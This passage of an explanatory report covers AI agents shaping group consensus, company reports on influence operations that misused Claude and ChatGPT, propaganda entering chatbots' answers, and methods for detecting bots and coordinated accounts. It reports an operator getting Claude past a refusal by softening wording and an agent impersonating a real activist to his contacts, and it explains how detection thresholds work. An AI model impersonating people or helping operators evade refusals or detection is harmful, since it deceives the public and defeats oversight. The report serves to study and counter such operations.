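In both of those experiments, one person faced a group made up entirely of AI agents. An online community is more likely to contain a mixture of people and agents, and the people also influence one another. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied mixed groups using a game similar to the naming game. In each of 40 rounds, 24 players met in random pairs. Both players in a pair saw the same abstract shape, made from the pieces of a tangram puzzle, and each wrote a sentence describing it. They then saw each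 other's sentence and earned more the closer the two were in meaning. Players knew that a partner might be a person or an AI, but not which.

To measure closeness, the researchers used a model that turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

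Identical lists score 1. The researchers measured the strength of a group's consensus as the average similarity between all pairs of players in the last round, adjusted for each player's usual style. To see who had adapted to whom, they also measured how far people moved towards the agents' first descriptions and how far agents moved towards the people's.

| Agents among the 24 players | People | Strength of consensus | Who adapted more |
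|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 | People |

A few agents slightly strengthened a consensus that people led. When agents made up a third or half of the group, it struggled to agree. When they made up three-quarters, the group agreed again, but on the agents' wording. The human-led group settled on descriptions of something like a sitting rabbit, while the agent-led group listed triangles and squares. The strength of agreement was similar in both groups, so measuring that alone would have missed the difference.

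The agents had no plan or position to promote and were told only to earn as many points as possible. They had influence because copies of the same model described the shape similarly from the start and then changed their descriptions less than people did. When Chen and colleagues told the eight agents in a group to stick to their own wording, overall agreement fell by a further 10%, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions.

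In Chen and colleagues' experiment, when agents were a third of the group, each agent used the words that lasted about one and a half times as often as each person did, soon after those words first appeared. Together, the agents accounted for roughly 44% of that early use. The paper states that they contributed 60.7% of the final words, but that figure is a score corrected for group size, on which 50% means equal influence per player.

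The bigger problem is that, judging by the numbers of participants, the researchers seem to have run only one session for each share of agents, with 79 people in all. Groups differ by chance, and one unusually stubborn or accommodating player can affect everyone else over 40 rounds. The paper's small p-values reflect differences among players within these sessions, so they cannot show that another group with eight agents would also have failed to agree. In a further session with eight agents running on a smaller model, consensus reached 0.73, as high as in the session with 18. That may be because the smaller model described the shape less consistently, as the researchers believe, or because the second group happened to get on better.

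Like the earlier naming game, this task leaves out most of what makes political norms hard to change. Players could not even stay silent, because they had to write something every round. All the human players were recruited from universities in China and wrote in English, which may have made ready-made phrases about triangles and squares more tempting to copy. The game is better evidence about how AI could standardise a community's vocabulary, including its names for political groups or policies, than about whether AI could make people hide their opinions.

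People in the session with 18 agents converged on their group's final description but agreed with it less than people in the session with three agents did. This resembles the gap between public behaviour and private attitudes, but the comparison includes only six people from the session with 18 agents.

### When people suspect bots

Fake accounts can also affect people who have stopped believing them. If readers assume that much of what they see comes from bots, they may ignore genuine opinions, accuse real people of being fake, or decide that posting is pointless. The experiments provide some evidence about trust and resistance, but almost none about whether people stop posting.

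After the shape game, Chen and colleagues showed players some of their past exchanges and asked whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. When players thought a partner was an AI, their willingness was about half a point lower on a five-point scale, after adjusting for how similar the descriptions were. The researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, so a player may have decided that a partner was an AI because they disliked its stilted description. In the session with 18 agents, the preference for human partners reversed, but that session included only six people.

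By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. The two findings may be compatible. Learning who wrote an argument about housing costs does not change how good the argument is, whereas twenty comments in favour of a housing estate are evidence of local support only if local people wrote them. If this is right, exposing fake accounts should do more to correct a false impression of popularity than to reverse the effect of their arguments on readers' opinions.

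Coordination among agents can backfire when people suspect it. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) analysed what their 127 participants had written about the group chats. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often concluded that the agents were coordinating to pressure them, and held more firmly to their original view. One participant wrote that a unanimous group "looked coordinated or scripted". Agents that switched sides without explanation also made some participants suspicious, although others became more confident as the agents converged. In some chats where two agents supported a participant's view and one dissented, people dismissed the supporters as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. An operator could exploit that reaction by staging some disagreement among its accounts.

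These are participants' own explanations, and everyone in the study already knew that the agents were artificial. The quality ratings, which the researchers did compare between randomly assigned groups, partly support these explanations. Participants rated unanimous opponents as less trustworthy and less useful than a group with one dissenter. But the unanimous agents disagreed with participants the whole time, and that alone may have lowered the agents' ratings.

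There is little sign that people's suspicion falls mainly on deceptive accounts. The Reddit users never openly questioned the Zurich accounts. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People who become warier without getting better at spotting deception will distrust honest speakers too.

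Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University quoted by Retraction Watch, worried that r/ChangeMyView would suffer in this way, because its members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. It is unknown whether fewer of them posted or conceded a point afterwards. The same loss of trust could keep a mistaken perceived norm in place. If the resident who supports the housing estate sees four neighbours defend it online but takes them for bots, she will still believe she is alone and will probably stay quiet. An operation opposing the estate would benefit from her suspicion without having to imitate anyone.

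None of these experiments randomly varied whether people suspected genuine speakers of being bots. Researchers could do this without repeating the Zurich team's deception by showing volunteers real comments from a forum where a platform had once removed fake accounts, and telling a random half about the removal. They would then ask everyone how many local people they thought held each view and whether they would post their own view, and repeat the questions some months later.

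## AI-assisted influence operations found in use

Influence operations have used language models since at least 2024, and most of what is known about how they do it comes from the companies that make the models. In September 2026, Anthropic described nine operations that had used its chatbot Claude. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns that used ChatGPT, and OpenAI published a further report in October. The companies are describing their own customers in these reports, and although the operations were real, outsiders can check only part of what the companies say about them.

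### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which the analyst Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, in 2020. It has six categories, according to how far the content has spread:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without catching on in any of them.
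3. It spreads between communities on several platforms.
4. Newspapers, radio or television pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it calls for violence.

A fake campaign against a fuel tax would be in Category One if only its own accounts and their few followers saw the posts. It would reach Category Four if the evening news reported the posts as public anger, and Category Six if the government then dropped the tax.

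| Operation | Where the content appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts praising the energy minister | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| Chinese "Tech and Tariffs" campaign | Comments and cartoons on X | One |
| French network of fake news sites | Its own websites and matching X accounts | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
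| Iranian exile group | The group's own media and supporting accounts | Two |
| Pro-Awami League videos in Bangladesh | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Iranian state propaganda institutions | Sympathetic channels on Iranian and foreign platforms | Three |
| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 accounts on several platforms | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

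OpenAI rated the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign and Anthropic rated the others. Anthropic did not rate its ninth case, in which four people used Claude to write and edit material for Russian state media.

A difference of one category means little. For example, Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. By Nimmo's definitions, that is closer to Category Two. The one operation in Category Four had a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded in 2017, years before anyone used Claude to write the station's scripts.

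The scale also measures only spread. A story that everybody shares as a joke can score higher than one that convinces a small town.

Anthropic reports that most of the content it found across the nine cases drew little or no genuine engagement. Operations that used state media reached the widest real audiences.

### Seventy newsrooms without journalists

Anthropic traced the French network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency, which in mid-2025 set up about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Each had invented reporters and a matching X account. More than 250 other fake X accounts commented on the articles and shared them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

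Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism. Every prompt asked for the same layout, with exact character limits and three or four links to other articles, partly to improve the sites' search rankings. The network sometimes slanted the same news story in opposite political directions for different countries.

People chose the countries, the political line and the format, and according to Anthropic the line changed with whoever was paying. The company could not identify the customers but suspects that at least one had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It describes a "heavy focus" on Congo, but the 318 articles it counted on the subject make up less than 4% of the total. The network's Congo page was its most shared in the early weeks, which is stronger evidence, but most of the fake personas following the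 network's X accounts were tied to Congo, so part of the apparent audience was fake.

Most of the articles attracted little visible engagement. Anthropic says it disrupted the network before it could build a real audience, so the low figures do not show what the network would have achieved in two or three years.

### A dashboard for Malaysian elections

The Malaysian platform sold a wider range of services. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations in its documents. The platform's operators used Claude to write software that combined census data with millions of voter records and profiled all 222 parliamentary constituencies by their divisions over race, religion and royalty.

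The same platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. The software first "warmed up" each account, making it behave like an ordinary user's before using it for political work. A separate fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, rewrote real Malaysian reporting under invented bylines. It also republished Russian and Chinese state media without naming the source.

People still made the political decisions. They picked the politicians to support or attack, and used a dashboard setting to choose how many artificial views each one should get. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account, but does not report who wanted them. When Claude refused to help with a document it had identified as political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on.

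Artificial views are an easy way to create synthetic consensus without an argument or persona, since a reader who sees a million views may conclude that a politician is popular. The dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify these numbers, and a company that sells influence has a reason to exaggerate them. Anthropic found no evidence that real communities had taken up the platform's content.

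### An AI agent with a shared memory

The third operation worked on behalf of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. At least four participants worked for media outlets belonging to its political wing. They used a shared LLM agent built on Claude, with memory files that carried over between sessions. The files listed banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One person added the group's founding doctrine so that others could reuse it.

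This arrangement replaced some of the supervision that a troll farm needs. Staff in separate workspaces followed the same playbook without visible signs of coordination, and the agent could keep producing content without a person directing every session. But staff still corrected the drafts and passed them to managers, and a committee approved the content. Anthropic thinks the group's leadership probably assigned the work centrally but could not confirm it.

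The operators also had the agent impersonate a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, and the operators then told it in Persian that it was now him. It held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know they were talking to an AI. The impersonation accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

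A friend's message is much better evidence of what one's own circle thinks than a stranger's post. The 30 contacts may therefore have mattered more than thousands of views, although nobody has measured what those contacts came to believe.

The operation's posts also replaced the slogan of Iran's 2022 protests, "Woman, Life, Freedom", with the group's own "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". This is the clearest attempt to change a convention among the nine cases. Anthropic gives no figures on the new slogan's adoption outside the group.

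### Comments, cartoons and invented reporters

The first campaign in OpenAI's June report, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", joined an existing American debate about data centres. Its operators, probably employees of a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills and posted the comments beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

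OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has a commercial interest in how people see critics of data centres. However, OpenAI says in its report that the debate is legitimate and the public's concerns are real. The fact that a foreign campaign repeats an opinion is not evidence that the opinion came from abroad.

The operators of "Tech and Tariffs" criticised US trade and technology policy. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. X accounts apparently from the same network falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no visible engagement.

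The operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, relied less on social media accounts. Iranian operators invented journalists and offered their articles to small and medium-sized websites. OpenAI found almost 100 articles by seven such journalists in about a dozen outlets, according to *Іран використовує ШІ для дискредитації США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article about the report. One of the seven, "Erwin B. Hoskins", was supposedly an American freelancer who opposed the US war against Iran. Russian operators set up a think tank in Latin America and apparently recruited local people who did not know whom they were working for.

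If an editor accepts an invented journalist's article, it reaches the outlet's existing readers, whereas a new X account starts with none. However, a count of a hundred published articles measures output, not readership, and a small website may have few readers.

### The 2026 midterms and propaganda in chatbots' answers

US officials expected foreign governments to use similar methods before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), published by Bloomberg in mid-October, cited people familiar with US intelligence and reported that Russia had been the most aggressive online, with China and Iran also active. Officials feared that someone was using AI to plan large campaigns against the vote, but it was not clear at the time whether this was happening.

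Five days later, just after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, describes the video as probably AI-generated and linked to Russia. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated the video's claims to users.

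Both articles appeared before election day, so they are evidence of attempts to influence voters, not of any effect on the result. View counts would not prove an effect either, because the Malaysian platform's customers could easily order views.

Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answers in two ways. Many chatbots search the web to answer questions, so an operator can publish pages for them to find and summarise. A model may also absorb propaganda from its training data. Researchers call deliberate attempts to exploit either route "LLM grooming".

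*Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes how a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank. The institute published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, none with a named author. The reports seem to have been aimed at search engines and AI assistants, since few people would read that many in a week.

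Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in the text used to train AI models, and showed that training open models on more of it could make them more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. A government that controls its domestic press can influence models this way without deliberately targeting them, because it already fills the web with its own views.

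It is much less certain how often this affects ordinary users. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) says only that models "occasionally" link to material from foreign information operations. Brandt's article argues that a chatbot can give a false claim more credibility than any social media post could. This is plausible for people who trust chatbots, but one video in Texas is not enough evidence to establish it.

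Chatbots could also mislead people about what others think. If a chatbot treats the French agency's 70 sites as 70 independent sources, it may report wide agreement when the view comes from one customer. Someone who reads only the answer is less likely to notice that the sites resemble one another. The Texas case involved a false claim about a candidate rather than about public opinion.

### How close these operations come to a swarm

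None of the three operations that Anthropic describes in most detail was a swarm. The French network had many accounts, but the model's documented work was writing and rewriting articles. The Malaysian platform managed its personas automatically, while people chose the targets and the number of views. The exile group's agent had a lasting memory but worked under a committee.

The Bangladeshi operation needed less supervision than any of these. One man's program, named "fake_news_3.py", requested batches of 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 prompts for images. Other software turned the results into videos and queued them on YouTube at least a month in advance. The operation had considerable autonomy but hardly adapted, because videos scheduled that far ahead could not reflect viewers' more recent comments.

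The strongest candidates are the crude but largely autonomous Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues reported in the New York Times. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a fuller reprint of the story, adds that nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts. The operators made these accounts look as if they belonged to ordinary Americans in major cities.

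Meta appears to have removed this network in August. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that accounts posing as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta had 79,400 followers. The operators wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose joint content, but none accepted. According to the Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*, the network had 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts.

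If it is the same network, the part on Meta's platforms was small enough for a few people to run by hand. According to Axios, Meta said the operators used AI to make some of the content, which is a much weaker claim than saying that agents ran the campaign. Meta may not have been able to see what was controlling the accounts. The Times's sources may have known more, but they were anonymous and the public cannot examine their evidence.

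One of the Israeli campaigns is also disputed. Officials told the Times that AI agents belonging to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, created thousands of accounts and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's election. According to the Jerusalem Post, the firm replied that it was doing defensive research. Its co-founder said it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and that the agents' comments had little success. Both versions involve many agents acting with real autonomy. Posting on both sides fits a test better than a campaign for one candidate, though it would also suit an operator who wanted to inflame the argument.

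The public evidence does not show these operations adapting to how people react. Meta wrote in August that operators had built AI into systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content" with little human involvement, but adapting content could mean only rewriting a post for another platform. In October, Schroeder and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts. Every case in Anthropic's report fits that description.

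### Operations missing from the record

An AI company can see an operator prepare an operation, but it can't follow the content once the operator posts it. A platform can see accounts, followers and replies, but neither the platform nor the AI company normally asks readers what they now believe about their neighbours.

Both also miss some operations entirely. In its June report, OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises open models that operators run on their own computers. No AI company can see what those operators ask the models to do. Outsiders learned about the Chinese firm GoLaxy through leaked documents. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the firm seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

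The known cases probably overrepresent careless operators. The Iranian state employees in Anthropic's report used foreign phone numbers to hide their location but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. More careful operators may be more effective, or they may hide so well that hardly anyone sees their posts. The published cases don't show which is more common.

### The dispute over the bottleneck

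Language models make propaganda much cheaper to write, but this should not make influence operations much more influential if writing was never what limited them. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued along these lines in 2023. People already ignore most of the misinformation available to them, and those who seek it out find it easily, so producing more should change little. On this view, influence operations are limited by attention and trust. DiResta leaves open whether the campaigns sway public opinion.

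The French network published nearly 9,000 articles that hardly anyone read, which supports the sceptics. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* also supports them. It analyses X accounts that the company identified as inauthentic and pro-Russian or pro-Chinese. The number of posts from these accounts halved between 2024 and 2026, even as text became easier to produce. The company concludes that the operators are probably using AI to improve quality. But the busiest operators may have become better at hiding, and the analysis would show the same fall if it missed their posts.

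Better writing does not necessarily earn more trust. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Publishing more without losing credibility saves the operator effort, but it does not amount to a gain in influence.

Others disagree with the sceptics, arguing that agents can do more than write. Schroeder and colleagues argue that persistent agents could answer criticism, learn how a community talks and gradually win its trust by appearing to be "someone like me". An Iranian network that Meta detected in late 2025 similarly tried to build relationships before introducing political messages. The Record reports that about 41,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram personas, but that real users engaged with them very little.

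Operators can also spread stories through people who already have an audience. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University measured this for Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that pays influencers to spread invented stories. They explain their method in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). One such story was that the wife of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could count posts on X containing both words and attribute nearly all of them to the story.

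In the week after each of 11 such stories, an average of 8% of posts about Zelenskyy concerned the story. That is a large share compared with the other operations here. The count presumably includes posts that mocked or corrected the stories, so it measures attention rather than belief. Linvill argues that attention can be enough, because politicians may mistake what people are talking about for what they think. If he is right, an operation could change what politicians perceive as the norm without persuading any voters.

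Storm-1516 reached its audience through influencers, the Russians in the Central African Republic through a radio station, and the Iranian exiles through one man's friends. The sceptics seem right that attention and trust are scarce, since the operations that gained them mostly did so through people or institutions that already had them. But AI can make this easier too. Imitating a man well enough to talk to his friends used to take a skilled writer who had studied him closely, whereas the exiles' AI agent learned to do it from his Telegram posts.

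These cases are a poor test of whether agents can earn trust from nothing, because doing so would probably take longer than many of the networks lasted. Most of LKM's commenting accounts, for example, dated from June and July 2025, and Anthropic noticed signs of coordination that September. An agent that gave good advice in a gardening group for two years before mentioning an election would have a better chance of earning trust, and investigators would have little reason to look at it during that time.

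## How coordinated accounts are detected

Researchers began by scoring individual accounts for signs that software runs them. Many have since turned to looking for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, because a well-made fake account can look ordinary until someone compares it with the rest of its network.

### Scoring one account at a time

The best-known tool for scoring accounts is Botometer, which a team at Indiana University released in May 2014 as BotOrNot. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a publicly available service that compared a Twitter account with known bots on more than a thousand features. These covered the account's profile, its contacts, who retweeted and mentioned whom, and the timing, wording and emotional tone of its posts.

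The developers trained a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, on accounts already labelled as bots or humans. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to an account, such as whether it follows far more accounts than follow it back, and then classifies it as a bot or a human. The bot score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot. A score of 0.76 therefore does not mean that the account has a 76% chance of being a bot, although *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) reports that users very often read it that way. The developers eventually switched to a scale from 0 to 5 to discourage this.

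Early versions of Botometer reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94 in their developers' own tests. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. Social scientists later used Botometer in hundreds of studies, including the work by Shao and colleagues on low-credibility articles.

*The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested version 3 of Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. It collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots openly described themselves as bots. Another set of accounts came from Botometer's own training data. The AUC was 0.93 for separating the American politicians from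 the bots, but only about 0.77 for separating the German politicians from the same bots.

Most studies have to classify each account as a bot or not, so they count every account that scores above some threshold as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser applied a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used, to a simulated population in which 15% of accounts were bots. Of the accounts above the threshold, 41% were human, and about 80% of the bots fell below it. When the German politicians were used as the human accounts, 76% of the accounts above the threshold were human. Scores also changed over the three months, and 27% of the new bots the researchers had collected were above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

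Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might really be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found one plausible case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went out automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted.

The developers also released version 4 of the tool, which has a separate classifier for each type of bot and generally uses whichever result is clearest. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020) explains that different types of bots have different identifying features. Fake followers follow many accounts and have few followers, while spambots that advertise products use a lot of adjectives. On six sets of accounts, most of them new to the tool, version 4 found 84% of the bots on average,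 compared with 42% for version 3. The share of flagged accounts that were bots rose from 52% to 64%. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that this is an improvement, but they think the problems with other languages and unstable scores remain.

### Why a small error rate produces many false accusations

How many genuine users a detector accuses depends on how rare fake accounts are. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine users:

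- Fakes flagged: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- Genuine users flagged: 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800
- Share of flagged accounts that are fake: 9,500 / (9,500 + 19,800) ≈ 32%

The detector classifies 98% of accounts correctly, but two out of three accounts it flags belong to genuine users. Catching every fake account would raise the share of flagged accounts that are fake only to 34%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 91%.

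Something similar happened in the test of version 3. The results imply that the 0.76 threshold wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the humans, but the test included almost six humans for every bot.

Version 4's results also look worse after this correction. In the largest test by Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, just over half of the 18,294 accounts were bots. The tool found 86% of the bots, and 70% of the accounts it flagged were bots, so it must have flagged about 39% of the humans. At the same error rates, if only 15% of accounts were bots, about 72% of the flagged accounts would be human. A researcher could flag fewer humans by choosing a stricter threshold, but would miss more bots.

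Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published research had counted as social bots and found no social bots among them. They define a social bot more narrowly than most, as an automated account that a malicious actor runs to manipulate public opinion. An account that automatically posts football scores would not qualify, so some of the accounts they inspected could still have been automated. Their result suggests that some published figures on political bots mostly reflect very active people and harmless software.

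### Finding accounts that are too similar

Even a perfect bot detector would miss a troll farm, because people run its accounts. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that detects coordination whether or not the accounts are automated. It assumes that genuine users act more or less independently, so a surprising similarity between accounts is evidence of coordination. The researchers could check bot scores in three of their five case studies, and in two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores.

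The usual version of the method, which Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, later tested on state campaigns, has five steps:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a kind of behaviour to compare, such as the links that accounts share. List what each account shared, and drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. Give rare items more weight, since thousands of unconnected people may share a newspaper's main story. If *n* is the number of times account *a* shared item *i*, *N* is the number of accounts in the data, and *Nᵢ* is the number that shared the item, then the weight is

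   w(a, i) = n × log(N / Nᵢ)

3. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts, the same measure that Chen and colleagues used to compare sentences:

   similarity(a, b) = Σ w(a, i) w(b, i) / (√Σ w(a, i)² × √Σ w(b, i)²)

The similarity score for two accounts is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they shared the same items in the same proportions. Analysts link the most similar pairs, discard all other links, and then extract the clusters. In the simplest version, a cluster contains all the accounts that can be reached from one another by following links.

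Suppose 1,000 accounts are discussing a fuel tax. A news story about it was shared by 500 of them, a bus timetable by 100, and two obscure blog posts by 10 each. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 0.3 for the news story, 1 for the timetable and 2 for each blog post. Three of the accounts shared the following, once each:

| Account | News story | Blog post 1 | Blog post 2 | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
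| A | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three similarities are:

- A and B: (2 × 2 + 2 × 2) / (2.84 × 3) ≈ 0.94
- B and C: (1 × 1) / (3 × 1.04) ≈ 0.32
- A and C: (0.3 × 0.3) / (2.84 × 1.04) ≈ 0.03

If every item counted equally, the figures would be 0.67, 0.41 and 0.41, so the weighting makes A and B stand out much more. With a threshold of 0.9, only the link between A and B remains. If a fourth account, D, were very similar to B but not to A, A, B and D would still form one cluster.

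The method can link A and B even if they have never followed or replied to each other, so it can find accounts whose operator has carefully kept them apart. But two people who happen to read the same blog would score just as high. Two shared posts are far too little evidence to act on, so researchers set a minimum level of activity in the first step. When Pacheco and colleagues compared retweets, for example, they left out accounts that had retweeted fewer than ten times.

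### What to compare, and how similar is too similar

The same calculation works for retweets, with each retweeted post as an item. Pacheco and colleagues used it on tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria that was the target of disinformation campaigns. They found one group of accounts that retweeted attacks on the White Helmets and another that retweeted messages supporting them.

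To compare posting times, the researchers divided the day into half-hour slots and treated each slot as an item. Accounts that repeatedly post in the same slots are counted as similar. Shorter slots miss many coordinated posts, while longer ones pick up coincidences. Fixed slots also separate a post at 11:59 from one at 12:01. Overlapping slots would avoid this but require more computation. The researchers were looking for accounts that talk up a cryptocurrency so that their owners can sell it at a profit. They found some, along with many clusters of spam and advertising unrelated to cryptocurrency.

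Researchers can also check both what accounts share and when they share it. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a study that linked accounts only if they had retweeted the same post within 10 seconds of its appearance. Few people read and retweet a post that quickly, and fewer do so repeatedly.

Detecting coordination from text takes an extra step, because operators can vary their wording. Luceri and colleagues compared the meanings of tweets, using the same kind of model that Chen and colleagues used for sentences. They linked two accounts if any tweet from one had a similarity of at least 0.7 to a tweet from the other, ignoring tweets of fewer than four words. Pacheco and colleagues instead looked for accounts that had used the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day. They reasoned that software can easily reword a message,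 but a campaign still needs its hashtags to reach people interested in the topic.

In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) reviewed 125 papers and concluded that researchers typically choose the threshold for coordination arbitrarily. A common rule is to keep a fixed share of the strongest links between accounts. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% or 1%. Di Marco and colleagues, who studied the 2019 UK election, classed accounts as coordinated if they were joined by the top 1% of similarity scores. This rule will label some accounts as coordinated in any dataset, even if everyone acted alone.

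A better threshold would come from a null model, which estimates how much similarity would arise by chance. A researcher could shuffle who shared what many times, holding each account's activity and each item's popularity fixed, and then keep only the connections between accounts that are stronger than nearly all those in the shuffled data. Pacheco and colleagues proposed this as future work. Some studies now use statistical filters, but Mannocci and colleagues write that the field still lacks well-defined null models. Even with shuffling, two supporters of the same party can appear coordinated when they are not, because their common interests lead them to share more of the same links than chance would predict.

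### Accuracy on known state campaigns

To measure accuracy, researchers need accounts whose true nature they know. Luceri and colleagues used about 9,700 accounts that Twitter had removed and attributed to state-backed campaigns from China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, and Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (combined). They compared these with about 159,000 other users who had used the same hashtags in the same periods.

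| Trace | AUC, earlier studies' thresholds | AUC, tuned thresholds | Cuban accounts covered | Russian accounts covered | Chinese accounts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared links | 0.61 | 0.72 | 44% | 94% | 77% |
| Same retweets | 0.55 | 0.69 | 94% | 59% | 58% |
| Hashtag sequences | 0.59 | 0.68 | 82% | 60% | 17% |
| Rapid retweets | 0.53 | 0.62 | 71% | 34% | 12% |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 | 73% | 90% | 32% |
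| All five combined | – | – | 97% | 97% | 84% |

The method did little better than guessing with the thresholds from earlier studies, which were deliberately strict to avoid accusing genuine users. Tuning the thresholds helped, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew which accounts belonged to the campaigns. The last three columns give the share of each campaign's accounts that appeared in the network at all. They show that no single trace is enough, because the Cuban accounts mostly retweeted the same posts while the Russian accounts mostly shared the same links.

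Luceri and colleagues improved on this by linking two accounts if any of the five traces connected them, and by judging an account by its position in the whole network instead of by its strongest link. An account ranked high if it resembled many accounts that also resembled many others. Together, these changes raised the average AUC to 0.83. Another model, trained on labelled accounts, reached about 0.94.

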